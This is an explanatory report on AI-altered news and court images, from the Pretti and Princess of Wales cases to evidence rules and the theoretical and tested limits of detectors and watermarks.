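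Briceño, who checked the image for PolitiFact, also uploaded it to Google's Gemini, which found a SynthID watermark. This is good evidence that Google's AI created or edited the picture, and it required no comparison with the video. However, the watermark does not show what the tool changed, so she needed the footage to check whether it had invented important details such as the gun or the head. The footage has limits too. A blurred frame can establish that the ring in the enhanced picture did not come from that frame, but not whether the second agent wore a ring.

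People on both sides of the argument used the image. A retired US general shared it in reply to statements by Trump administration officials about the shooting, and others cited it as proof that Pretti was armed. On 29 January, Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, displayed it on the Senate floor in a speech condemning the killing. His office told AFP the next day that staff had not realised the image had been "slightly edited" and regretted the mistake. The general and the senator's staff both seem to have overlooked that one agent in the image had no head, so busy people can miss even obvious errors.

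A post described a related video as "AI enhanced", but the video showed a gunshot that was not in the original footage, with a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks from a bullet hitting the pavement. Duke (2026) argued in *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* that it should have been labelled "AI-Generated". Because the video was based on real footage, "AI-edited" would be more exact, but Duke was right that "enhanced" led viewers to expect only better picture quality.

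### A nurse's portrait and a designer handbag

Pretti's portrait caused a separate dispute. The original was his official picture from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, but the circulating copy was of poor quality because it was a photograph of a photograph. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), an unknown person ran this copy through a generative model. The model broadened his shoulders, tanned his skin, made his nose less pronounced and garbled the embroidered text on his shirt.

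The cable channel MS NOW aired this version. Fox News reported that viewers noticed it differed from a similar picture supplied by Pretti's union, and some critics accused the channel of making him more handsome. MS NOW said it had taken the picture from the internet without realising that AI had altered it. It later acknowledged the alteration in an editor's note, according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW*. The Daily Mail and International Business Times had run the same image, which makes the channel's explanation more plausible.

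Comparing the portrait with the original proved that it had been changed, but not who changed it or why. PetaPixel suggests that AI models tend to make people better-looking, which would explain the change without any intent to flatter. One portrait is not enough to test that idea, but it does show that comparing two pictures cannot distinguish a deliberately flattering edit from a careless request for more sharpness.

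On 3 November 2026, the reporter Olivia Reingold attended an election-night event for Abdul El-Sayed, who won a US Senate seat in Michigan. She posted a photograph of a woman, along with a list of luxury brands she said she had spotted there. Vanity Fair pointed out that the bag and shoes seemed to have details that the real designs lack. Reingold then said that she had used ChatGPT "to brighten and sharpen" the picture, according to The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*. She defended the post, writing that "the observation holds" and that the woman was real, wore Valentino shoes and carried a Chanel bag.

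She may be right about what the woman wore, since she was there. But readers now have to rely on her word, because the altered photograph can no longer support it. Small details such as stitching and clasps distinguish a designer bag from an imitation, and a model is likely to invent those details. A wrong clasp might mean that ChatGPT redrew a real Chanel bag or that the woman was carrying a copy. The unprocessed file could help to establish which.

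### The Princess of Wales and an edit by hand

Altered pictures also fail news standards when nobody suspects AI. On 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children, her first official picture since abdominal surgery in January. AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty Images distributed it, then withdrew it the same day. AP pointed to a misalignment around Princess Charlotte's left hand. Other observers found mismatches in the clothing, and the file's metadata showed that it had been saved in Adobe Photoshop.

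The next day the princess apologised and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing. The palace did not release an unedited version, so the public never learned exactly what had changed. The visible mismatches were enough for the agencies to stop vouching for the picture, because their rules forbid altering the content of a news picture by any method.

The metadata showed that the file had passed through an editing program, which is also true of many honest photographs, but it did not show whether the changes were harmless. If the edits involved no AI, the EU's AI Act would not have covered the picture, even though it caused far more public suspicion than most AI-enhanced photographs.

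### A genuine photograph that people took for AI

People can also be wrong to suspect a photograph. In July 2026, during rumours about Senator Mitch McConnell's health, his office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. Social media users said it was AI-generated or was taken during a hospital stay in 2023. Grok repeated the claim about the 2023 stay as fact.

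*Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) describes PolitiFact's checks on the photo. Matthew Stamm, who researches image forensics at Drexel University, analysed the pixels with a technique from his laboratory and found no evidence of AI generation. Hany Farid's team at GetReal Security, a company that makes tools to detect manipulated media, examined the faces, lighting and shading and reached the same conclusion. Verification tools from OpenAI and Google found no signals from those companies' generators.

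None of these results could prove that the picture was genuine. A picture made with another company's model, for example, would normally lack a SynthID watermark too, and forensic detectors make errors. Stamm added that there is no certain way to date a photograph after it has been sent online, because transmission can change the metadata.

The newspaper in McConnell's hand was better evidence of the date. It matched the Washington Post's sports page for Sunday 12 July, the day the office released the photograph. For the 2023 theory to be true, somebody must have inserted the page later, and the forensic checks found no sign of that. Stamm explained that distance, viewing angle and a camera's normal compression blur small print in the way that critics had cited as proof of AI.

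The critics treated blur as a sign of AI, but in Auckland and Minneapolis AI had removed the blur. Text on a distant object is often soft and unreadable in a genuine photograph. Crisp but meaningless lettering, as on Pretti's shirt, is a better reason for suspicion.

### Washington v. Puloka

Unlike newspaper readers, courts can hear from experts under oath and often have the source file. The court's reasoning in *Washington v. Puloka*, a case about video, also applies to still images.

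Joshua Puloka faced murder charges over a 2021 shooting that killed three people outside a bar near Seattle. He claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed part of the incident on a phone, but the video was blurred and low-resolution. The defence wanted to show the jury a version that a videographer had processed with software from Topaz Labs to make it easier to follow.

The prosecution's expert, the forensic video analyst Grant Fredericks, compared the source with the processed version, which had about sixteen times as many pixels. He testified that the software had added and removed detail, so that shapes and edges no longer matched what the camera had recorded. Such changes matter in a self-defence case, where what the jury believes can depend on the position of a hand over a few frames.

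The defence's videographer was experienced in film production but had no forensic training. He did not know what material the software company had used to train its models, or whether the models relied on generative AI. Without this information, nobody in court could examine how the software had produced a particular edge. By contrast, a forensic analyst who enlarges a frame by simple interpolation can state the formula, and the other side can repeat the calculation.

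Washington State uses the *Frye* test for novel scientific evidence, which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept a method. Video producers routinely use AI enhancement, but Judge Leroy McCullough ruled in March 2024 that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. They had not peer-reviewed or accepted the method, and they could not reproduce its results. The original recording remained available, but he excluded the enhanced version, adding that it risked confusing the jury and causing a lengthy side dispute about the software.

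The judge's decision seems right on the evidence he had. A juror who has seen a sharp version of the video may find it hard to look at the blurred one without filling in the same detail, and cross-examination works poorly when the witness cannot explain the method. The defence's position still has some merit, because jurors could have watched both versions, heard Fredericks explain the differences and made up their own minds, as they do with other disputed evidence. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and another judge might accept a method that forensic analysts had tested and published.

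### US evidence rules for AI-altered exhibits

No federal rule of evidence in force specifically covers AI-made or AI-altered exhibits. Judges apply the general rules that courts and lawmakers developed for photographs, copies and scientific instruments.

Rule 901 requires the party offering an exhibit to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. This standard is low, and for a photograph, a witness who was present can usually meet it by testifying that the picture fairly and accurately shows the scene. An honest witness could easily say this of the Auckland picture without having looked at the logo. If an exhibit comes from a technical process, the party can instead show that the process produces an accurate result, which is difficult for a tool that estimates missing detail.

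Other evidence rules also allow objections to enhanced photographs. Rule 1002 generally requires the original when a party wants to prove what a photograph shows. Rule 1003 accepts a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or it would be unfair to use the copy. A file with AI-generated detail is arguably not a duplicate, because a duplicate must reproduce the original accurately. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. If an expert presents the enhancement, Rule 702 requires the party to show that the method is probably reliable and that the expert probably applied it reliably.

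An advisory committee of the federal judiciary has worked on two additions to the rules of evidence. It published one of them, proposed Rule 707, for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if they would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Under federal rulemaking procedure, the proposal could not take effect before December 2027.

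Rule 707 would stop a party from avoiding questions about reliability by submitting the software's output without calling an expert. It would have made little difference in *Puloka*, where an expert testified. The rule also depends on the court knowing that AI was used, so it would not help with a picture that a party passes off as an ordinary photograph.

The committee drafted a separate provision, Rule 901(c), for suspected fakes. The party challenging an exhibit would first have to present evidence that could support a finding that AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. The party offering the exhibit would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a stricter standard than Rule 901 now sets. In 2025 the committee kept the draft in reserve and did not publish it for comment. One argument for waiting was that courts had seen few such disputes and could handle them under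 existing rules. Under the draft, a challenger without access to the original file may not have enough evidence to meet the first requirement.

States can act separately, as Louisiana has. Since August 2025, it has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it in court. This makes the lawyer, who is best placed to ask a client for the original file, responsible for the first check.

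### What settled each case

| Case | What raised suspicion | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Auckland bass | Squier logo on a Fender | The known instrument, its seller and a police admission |
| Westbrook drug seizure | Gibberish text, hazy edges | The original photograph and a police admission |
| Vancouver drug seizure | An AI label on X, wrong numbers on banknotes | A police admission and the cropped original |
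| Pretti frame | Headless agent, distorted hands | Verified video, supported by a watermark |
| Pretti portrait | Difference from the union's copy | The official portrait and an editor's note |
| Campaign photograph | Details missing from the real products | The reporter's admission |
| Princess of Wales | Misaligned sleeve and hand | The princess's admission |
| McConnell | Blurred newspaper text | A dated newspaper, supported by forensic checks |
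| *Puloka* | The defence disclosed the enhancement | Expert comparison with the source recording |

In these cases, people generally became suspicious because they knew something about the subject, such as what a Squier costs or where a sleeve should end. An earlier version of the picture or the person responsible then confirmed the suspicion. No forensic detector settled a case alone. The police forces and the reporter admitted the enhancement quickly, partly because they had published the pictures under their own names. Someone posting anonymously has less reason to answer questions, and nobody has identified who enhanced Pretti's portrait.

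However, this record cannot show how often enhancement alters a photograph's content. The number of known cases depends on three quantities:

known cases = altered pictures × share noticed × share reported

Nine cases could come from ten altered pictures or from ten million. The number of cases might rise because more police officers use AI, viewers have become more alert or editors find the subject more newsworthy. As tools improve, people may notice a smaller share of altered pictures, so cases could drop even as the number of such pictures grows.

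Reported cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to spot or check. Logos, banknotes and missing heads are conspicuous, and deaths that make national news attract fact-checkers with several videos to compare. If software had slightly changed the shape of a dent in an insurance photograph, probably nobody would have noticed or reported it. The Auckland police could have posted many other enhanced photographs without a complaint if the invented details had been plausible. Successful debunkings cannot show how well people or software detect alterations, because they exclude the failures. Measuring that requires tests on images whose history the testers already know, including altered images that everybody accepts as genuine.

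## What detection can prove in principle

Tests on images of known origin show how well one detector did on one collection, while theory can set limits for every possible detector. Much of this theory began with AI-written text, but the central results hold for any kind of data, and several papers have extended them to images.

### Two overlapping groups of pictures

Imagine 100 camera photographs, 100 AI-generated images and a detector that measures only how much fine noise each picture contains. With invented numbers, the two groups might divide like this:

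| Noise level | Camera photographs | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 40 |
| Medium | 30 | 40 |
| High | 60 | 20 |

The detector makes the fewest errors by picking the more common group at each noise level, so it flags every picture with low or medium noise. It catches 80 of the 100 generated images but also flags 40 photographs, so it gets 60 of the 200 pictures wrong, or 30 percent. No other rule based on noise could do better, because the detector cannot distinguish between pictures at the same level.

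Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the groups are. To calculate it, take the smaller of the two shares at each noise level and add them up: 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.60. This is the overlap, and TV is whatever remains, here 0.40. A TV of 0 means that the groups are identical, and a TV of 1 means that no picture could belong to both. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the smallest average error that any detector can achieve when both groups are equally common:

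smallest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

With a TV of 0.40, this gives the same 30 percent.

Real detectors examine millions of pixel values, which usually separates the groups much better than noise alone. The principle is the same, although the calculation covers every possible image instead of three noise levels. Schnell points out that no algorithm can separate two groups better than the data allow, and that a crude measurement can lose some of the separation.

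### A ceiling on every detector

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all possible score thresholds with a figure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector:

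AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof uses two limits on a detector's catch rate, which is the share of generated images it catches. At any threshold, the catch rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it can never exceed 1. On a graph of the catch rate against the false positive rate, the best curve these limits allow starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and then stays flat. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula.

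If TV is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is not much better than guessing. If TV is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.875. For some pairs of groups, no detector can reach the ceiling. In the noise example, the ceiling is 0.82, but the best detector reaches only 0.74.

The limit is tighter when false positives must be rare. With a TV of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, a detector can catch at most 51 percent of generated images. Catching 90 percent at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, so the groups must hardly overlap.

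Nobody knows the total variation distance between photographs and the output of current image generators, because there are too many possible images to count. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that this distance shrinks as models improve. Their evidence comes from a small artificial language and from four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The larger GPT-2 models produced output closer to human text. The same trend is plausible for images, but these experiments don't establish it.

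Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, proved a related result for images. If a generator reproduces the distribution of real photographs exactly, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common group. In a collection with 70 percent photographs, calling every image a photograph would be right 70 percent of the time. The title is broader than the proof, which covers only a perfect generator. Some detection remains possible as long as the distributions of generated images and real photographs differ.

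Their experiments, with small generators trained on 19 image collections, suggest that detection is easiest for moderately complex collections. The generators copied simple collections almost perfectly, and the variety in very complex ones hid the generators' mistakes. On a set of medical images, detection also improved as the resolution rose from 32 to 128 pixels per side.

Looking at more pictures from the same source also gives more information. Chakraborty and colleagues showed in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that if the two distributions differ at all, TV approaches 1 as the number of samples from one source grows. Suppose an account posts 20 pictures, all from a camera or all from a generator, and the noise detector flags the account if at least 13 have low or medium noise. If the pictures are independent of one another, this rule would catch about 97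 percent of generator accounts and wrongly flag about 2 percent of camera accounts, even though the detector is wrong on 30 percent of single pictures. This could help a platform that investigates fake accounts, but not an editor who has only one photograph of an explosion.

The formula also treats "photographs" as one known group. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the bound assumes a known distribution of human writing, and Schnell argues that no such standard distribution exists. Photographs have the same problem because they include scanned prints, raw files and heavily processed phone snapshots. A detector for general use has to work on all of them, including the kind that most resembles generated images.

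### Why light enhancement is hardest to detect

Pictures rarely stay as the camera or generator saved them. People take screenshots, and websites shrink and compress uploads, so a useful detector has to give the same answer after small changes. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) analysed how this tolerance limits a detector's accuracy.

They used a different measure, the Wasserstein distance, or W. Imagine pairing every picture in one group with a picture in the other so that the average difference within the pairs is as small as possible. That average is W. The differences are between the detector's internal descriptions of the pictures rather than between raw pixels. If random noise of strength σ must never change the detector's answer, the ceiling has a familiar form:

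AUROC ≤ ½ + ψ − ψ²/2

ψ replaces TV here and depends on the size of W relative to σ. For noise that follows a bell curve, the ceiling is 0.99 if W is three times σ, 0.81 if they are equal and 0.68 if W is half of σ. The full theorem allows the detector to change its answer occasionally, which raises the ceiling slightly. In experiments with manipulated faces, Saberi and colleagues found that detectors trained to tolerate more noise became less accurate, as the theorem predicts.

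This explains why lightly enhanced photographs are hard to separate from ordinary ones. Each enhanced photograph can be paired with its original, and W can't be larger than the average difference within these pairs. If a tool only removes a little noise, that difference is tiny, and so is W. A wholly AI-generated image has no original, and even the photograph most like it may differ a great deal.

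The limit is less strict for unaltered files. A noise-removal network may leave a faint but very regular trace, and a detector that only has to work on unaltered files could learn to recognise it. But the trace may not survive the first upload. AI processing can also hide other traces. *TGIF2* (2026), a benchmark of AI-edited images, found that generative upscaling weakened the signals some forensic methods rely on.

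An edit with a small W can still be harmful, as can one with small pixel differences. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) tests enlarged text separately because invented letters can easily change how people interpret an image.

### Strong and weak watermarks

Watermarks make detection easier because the tool's maker decides in advance what signal to look for. The distributions of marked images and photographs may hardly overlap, so the highest possible AUROC can be close to 1.

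The maker can also calculate the false positive rate instead of estimating it from sample photographs. As Zhang, Edelman and colleagues explain in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), the watermark depends on a random secret key, so a picture made without the key can match only by chance. Suppose a watermark consists of 64 bits and the detector accepts up to eight wrong ones. About one in 3.6 billion unmarked pictures would then pass. No one can calculate a forensic detector's false positive rate this way, because its errors depend on what photographs look like.

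The main result of *Watermarks in the Sand* is less encouraging. It concerns strong watermarks, which an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without clearly lowering the picture's quality. (A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes.) Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge whether a picture answers the original prompt as well as the marked one did.
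2. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and such changes can eventually connect any good picture to any other.

The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even the name of the watermarking method. The result rests partly on a counting argument. A watermark with a low false positive rate can appear in only a small share of the good pictures that would answer a prompt, so many good unmarked pictures must exist. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, the simpler version of the theorem gives the attacker about a 45 percent chance of success, and a fuller version with broader assumptions gives close to 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, since judging a picture is usually easier than making one.

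In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) replied that the assumptions are hard to meet in practice. They tested three text watermarks. Even after hundreds of changes, language models could always tell which of two starting texts a passage came from, so the changes had not moved the passage far enough from the original. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77 percent against human ratings. Attacks removed the watermark 26 percent of the time, and only about 10 percent of the time if the text also had to satisfy human reviewers. The researchers also doubt that small changes can connect all good outputs, because a story halfway between *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would probably be incoherent.

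This is a fair objection to calling removal inevitable, but the study used ten volunteer reviewers and did not test images, and better automated judges could change the result.

The theorem also allows the attacker to end up with a different picture, as long as it fits the prompt equally well. That is enough for an attacker who wants any convincing photograph of a flood. It is less useful to one who has an AI-enhanced photograph of a particular arrest, because the result must still show that arrest. The theorem would cover this case only if "quality" included faithfulness to the event, which would make both assumptions harder to satisfy.

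Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) later made the limits more precise in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*. They dropped the assumptions about judging quality and studied how much damage a watermark's hidden code can take. If the code is binary, no watermark of the kind they studied remains reliable once an attacker can alter more than half of the bits, because the attacker can then make the code look random. With four symbols instead of two, the limit is three quarters. They also constructed codes that work right up to the limit, so nobody can improve on it within their model. These limits refer to symbols altered in the hidden code, which is not the same as pixels altered in the image.

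*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves that no image watermark can meet all four of these conditions: its detector always recognises marked images, it almost never flags unmarked ones, nobody without the key can notice the watermark, and the watermark survives every change that preserves the picture's quality. Designers must therefore compromise, usually on survival. Saberi and colleagues showed that subtle watermarks have the same weakness as light enhancement, because a marked picture is very close to its unmarked version. They still concluded that a robust watermark is "not necessarily impossible".

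Researchers can also prove more modest guarantees. The watermark in *Spread them Apart* (2025) provably survives any change that alters each pixel's value by less than a stated amount. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) seeks guarantees against attackers with restricted access to the detector. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider weak watermarks useful for keeping AI output out of training data and for making casual misuse less convenient. Weak watermarks can also support labelling rules by identifying many AI-edited photographs, since most people who tidy up a photograph with AI have no reason to attack its watermark.

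### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 2 percent are manipulated, and its detector catches 90 percent of the manipulated images and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 18,000 images and wrongly flag 49,000.

| | Manipulated | Not manipulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
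| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 67,000 flagged images, only 18,000 (27 percent) are manipulated. Unmanipulated images outnumber manipulated ones by 49 to 1, so the detector produces more false flags than correct ones, even with a low error rate on unmanipulated images and a high success rate on manipulated ones.

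Even if the detector caught all 20,000 manipulated images, the share of correct flags would rise only to 29 percent. If it still caught 90 percent of them but cut its false positive rate to 0.1 percent, it would wrongly flag 980 images, and 95 percent of its flags would be correct. That would require a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.9, which light enhancement may not produce.

Light AI enhancement could also cause the false alarms. If a tenth of the unmanipulated images had gone through an AI noise filter and the detector flagged half of those, they would account for all 49,000 false alarms.

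The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common AI-generated material is where the detector is used. Schnell gives the example of a text detector that correctly classifies 95 percent of AI-written essays and 95 percent of human-written ones. If 1 percent of essays are AI-written, only 16 percent of its flags are correct. If half are AI-written, 95 percent of the same detector's flags are correct. A vendor that tests on equal numbers of real and fake pictures is therefore reporting results for a mix that a newspaper or insurer may never encounter.

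A flag can still be good evidence. The platform's detector flags 90 percent of manipulated images and 5 percent of others, so a flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by 18. For a random upload, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 18 to 49, which is the 27 percent above. If an editor already thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a picture is manipulated, perhaps because a hand looks wrong, a flag raises that to about 89 percent. A flag from a second detector could raise the odds by the same factor again, but only if the detector makes different mistakes. Two detectors trained on similar pictures may both be wrong about the same photograph.

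The absence of a flag is also evidence that an image has not been manipulated. About 0.2 percent of the 933,000 images that the detector passes are manipulated, compared with 2 percent of all the images screened. That may be enough for a platform sorting holiday pictures, but a court would need more evidence before relying on a single exhibit.

Users also need to know what a detector's score means. Schnell notes that a result such as "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled score or a ranking against some reference collection, rather than the probability that AI made the picture. Even a score that is a probability depends on how common AI-generated material was in the data the developer used to calibrate the detector.

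### What a mark shows, and what its absence shows

A valid watermark or signed record is strong evidence that a particular tool handled a picture, unless someone has forged it. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that people can make human-written text pass as watermarked, and Saberi and colleagues showed the same for real images.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) sets out what protection against forgery would require. Anyone could check the watermark, but nobody without the secret signing key could produce an image that passes, even after collecting many marked ones, except by changing a marked image in a permitted way, such as compressing it. The exception is needed because a watermark that disappeared after every small change would be of little use. But it means that a valid watermark doesn't guarantee that the image is unchanged since it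 was marked.

A mark also doesn't show what the tool did unless it records the individual edits. The SynthID watermark in the Minneapolis frame didn't record them, so identifying the changes still required comparing the frame with the video.

The absence of a mark proves much less. The picture may come from an ordinary camera, from an AI tool that adds no marks, or from one whose mark was later lost. Sadasivan and colleagues observe that watermarking can prevent misuse only if all the major generators adopt it, because a dishonest user can choose one that doesn't.

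Suppose that 40 percent of the manipulated images in the platform's million carry a readable mark and that no other images do. That leaves 992,000 unmarked images, of which 12,000 are manipulated, so a missing mark lowers the chance that an image is manipulated only from 2 percent to 1.2 percent. If 99 percent of manipulated images carried a readable mark, the chance would fall to 0.02 percent, and a missing mark would be quite reassuring. The value of a missing mark as evidence therefore depends on how many tools add marks and how well those marks survive, which can only be established by measurement.

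Even if these methods were perfect, they could not prove that what a picture shows is true. They provide evidence about how someone made the picture, and a genuine photograph can show a staged event or carry a false caption. Zhang and colleagues think that with disinformation, checking the source often matters more than finding out whether AI was involved. In the Reddit user's moon test, the phone photographed an image of the moon on a computer screen. If the phone had signed that picture, the signature would have been valid and the record would have correctly named the camera, even though the picture did not show the real moon.

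## Tests of detectors that look for traces in the image

Nobody can calculate how much generated images differ from photographs, so researchers test detectors on images whose origin they know. The results mean different things depending on which trace a detector looks for.

### What each method looks for

Sensor noise is the trace most closely tied to a particular camera. The cells of a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity to light, so every picture from that camera carries the same faint pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity or PRNU. An analyst estimates the pattern from the camera's other photographs and looks for it in the disputed one. If the pattern is there, the picture very probably came from that camera. If it is missing from one patch, that patch was replaced or reprocessed, but the analyst can't tell from this whether AI was involved. A newspaper checking an anonymous upload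 usually can't run this test, because it rarely has the camera or its other pictures.

JPEG compression also leaves traces. It works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and saving a file twice leaves traces of the first save in the second. A patch from another picture usually has a different compression history from its surroundings, so a mismatch is evidence of local editing, by hand or with AI. According to *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025), forensic tools for ordinary JPEG do not transfer to JPEG AI, a new standard that compresses pictures with a neural network, and the traces JPEG AI leaves are easy to confuse with those of generated images.

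Many generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a network called a decoder then expands into pixels. The decoder tends to leave regular patterns and remove fine noise, and both effects are visible in the picture's frequency spectrum, which separates coarse detail from fine. A positive result means a decoder probably produced the pixels, but the scene may still be real, because a decoder can also process a photograph.

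Most current detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on large sets of photographs and generated images. A positive result means that the picture resembles the generated images in the training set more than it resembles the photographs. The resemblance may have little to do with AI, because in some published collections the two groups also differ in compression and resolution, and a network can score well by detecting those differences.

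General-purpose multimodal models, such as those behind chatbots that accept pictures, can also assess whether an image is fake. They may draw on visual flaws, captions or knowledge of the event, so a positive result is closer to an informed opinion than to a measurement. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire, which one model, Kimi-K3, flagged partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire.

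### Unfamiliar generators and reposted files

Developers often report near-perfect scores on images similar to their training data. For *LAION-Mobile* (2026), von Stryk and Keuper tested eleven published detectors, plus a variant of one, on 10,000 images from a recent competition that mixes photographs with the output of modern generators. The eleven detectors' previously reported AUROC scores ranged from 0.85 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. On the competition images, scores fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, no detector caught more than 13.5 percent of the AI images. The researchers had first reproduced most of the older results they could check, so an installation error is unlikely to explain the drop.

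New generators account for part of the drop. In *TGIF2*, the research detector B-Free almost perfectly distinguished photographs from pictures redrawn by two older Stable Diffusion models. On pictures from the newer FLUX.1 models, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.88.

However, novelty alone doesn't explain which generators are hard to detect. For *REALIS* (2026), Gushchin, Abud and colleagues built a collection of 1.43 million images using 42 generators, with prompts written from descriptions of real photographs so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising typical AI subjects. Even after retraining on part of this collection, most detectors performed poorly on images from Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo. Images from Playground v2.5 were easy for them to detect, although that generator was not in the training data.

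Gushchin and colleagues also applied one to five changes in sequence to the test images, such as blurring, recompression and cropping. On the hardest processed set, the best conventional detector without retraining scored 0.550. Repeated compression mainly made detectors miss AI images, while compression with neural networks mainly made them flag real images as AI. Some of the changes were deliberate attacks, so this test is harsher than ordinary reposting.

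*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) used images that had been shared several times on social media and also found that current detectors have serious limits. Yu and colleagues ran B-Free on this collection, which also includes pictures photographed from a screen. B-Free's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs accepted, was 72 percent. It scored 97 percent on a standard collection of images from diffusion models.

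### Images that circulated online

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 1,975 images with photorealistic faces that people had flagged as possibly manipulated in 2024, through the free checking service TrueMedia.org or on X. The AUROC of three open-source image detectors was on average 45 percent lower on these images than on the collections their developers had used. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90 percent accuracy.

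People had flagged many of these images because they were hard to judge, which makes the test harder than one using a random sample, though not impossible. When a second person rechecked 269 of the images, the two labellers sometimes disagreed about whether there was enough evidence to decide, but never about whether an image was real or fake.

Yu and colleagues published a more recent test in October 2026. They collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many in support of claims about news events, and 638 credited photographs of similar subjects. Ten conventional detectors caught 28 percent of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the photographs. Six multimodal models built for forensics caught 39 percent and wrongly flagged 18 percent. Eight general-purpose models did best, catching 52 percent and wrongly flagging 6 percent.

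Part of the general-purpose models' lead comes from clues outside the picture. When the researchers cropped 126 images from posts or collages to the picture itself, GPT-5.6-sol's catch rate on them fell from 62 to 34 percent. One crop removed a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The models' training data may also have included some of these pictures, or articles debunking them. The models would probably do worse on a new forgery that nobody has written about.

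In older tests, the accuracy of commercial detectors varied greatly with the type of picture. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), the detector Hive was 98 percent accurate on artwork and never flagged a human artist's work. In *AI Detectors are Poor Western Blot Classifiers* (2024), a test on laboratory images of proteins, Hive missed 39 of 48 AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 6 of 48 genuine ones. Another detector, Is It AI, missed only 2 but wrongly flagged 22. These products have since changed, so the figures don't describe their current versions, but a buyer still can't assume that a score on one kind of picture applies to another.

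### Pictures with only one altered region

Partly altered photographs also require a different kind of tool. Localisation software marks the changed region, whereas an ordinary detector gives one verdict for the whole image, and the two fail on opposite kinds of edit.

*TGIF2* includes 271,788 altered versions of 3,124 photographs. When a user asks a generative model to replace an object, the model usually redraws the entire picture, including the parts that should stay the same. Some programs save this regenerated picture. Others cut out the new object and paste it into the original file, which forensic researchers call splicing.

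The benchmark scores localisation by how well the marked pixels match the altered ones:

F1 = 2 × correctly marked pixels / (marked pixels + altered pixels)

Localisation tools mark the pixels they identify as altered, and are scored on how closely those pixels match the region that was actually altered. A tool that marks 1,000 pixels, 800 of them inside an altered region of 1,000 pixels, scores 0.8. CAT-Net scored 0.89 on spliced pictures and 0.02 on fully regenerated ones, while TruFor fell from 0.75 to 0.14. When a model regenerates the whole picture, the altered region no longer has a different history from the rest.

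Several detectors that classify the whole image recognised the fully regenerated pictures well. The benchmark didn't score these detectors on spliced pictures, because they consistently fail on them.

Upscaling can also hide a spliced edit. The researchers enlarged spliced pictures to four times their width and height with Real-ESRGAN, a popular AI upscaler, and then shrank them back. The score of CAT-Net, a splice detector, fell from 0.87 to 0.07. With ordinary interpolation instead of AI, it fell only to 0.73. Someone who uses AI to sharpen an edited photograph just to make it look better may erase the evidence of the edit.

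The benchmark calculated localisation scores only on altered pictures, so even the good scores don't measure how often the software wrongly marks a region in an untouched photograph.

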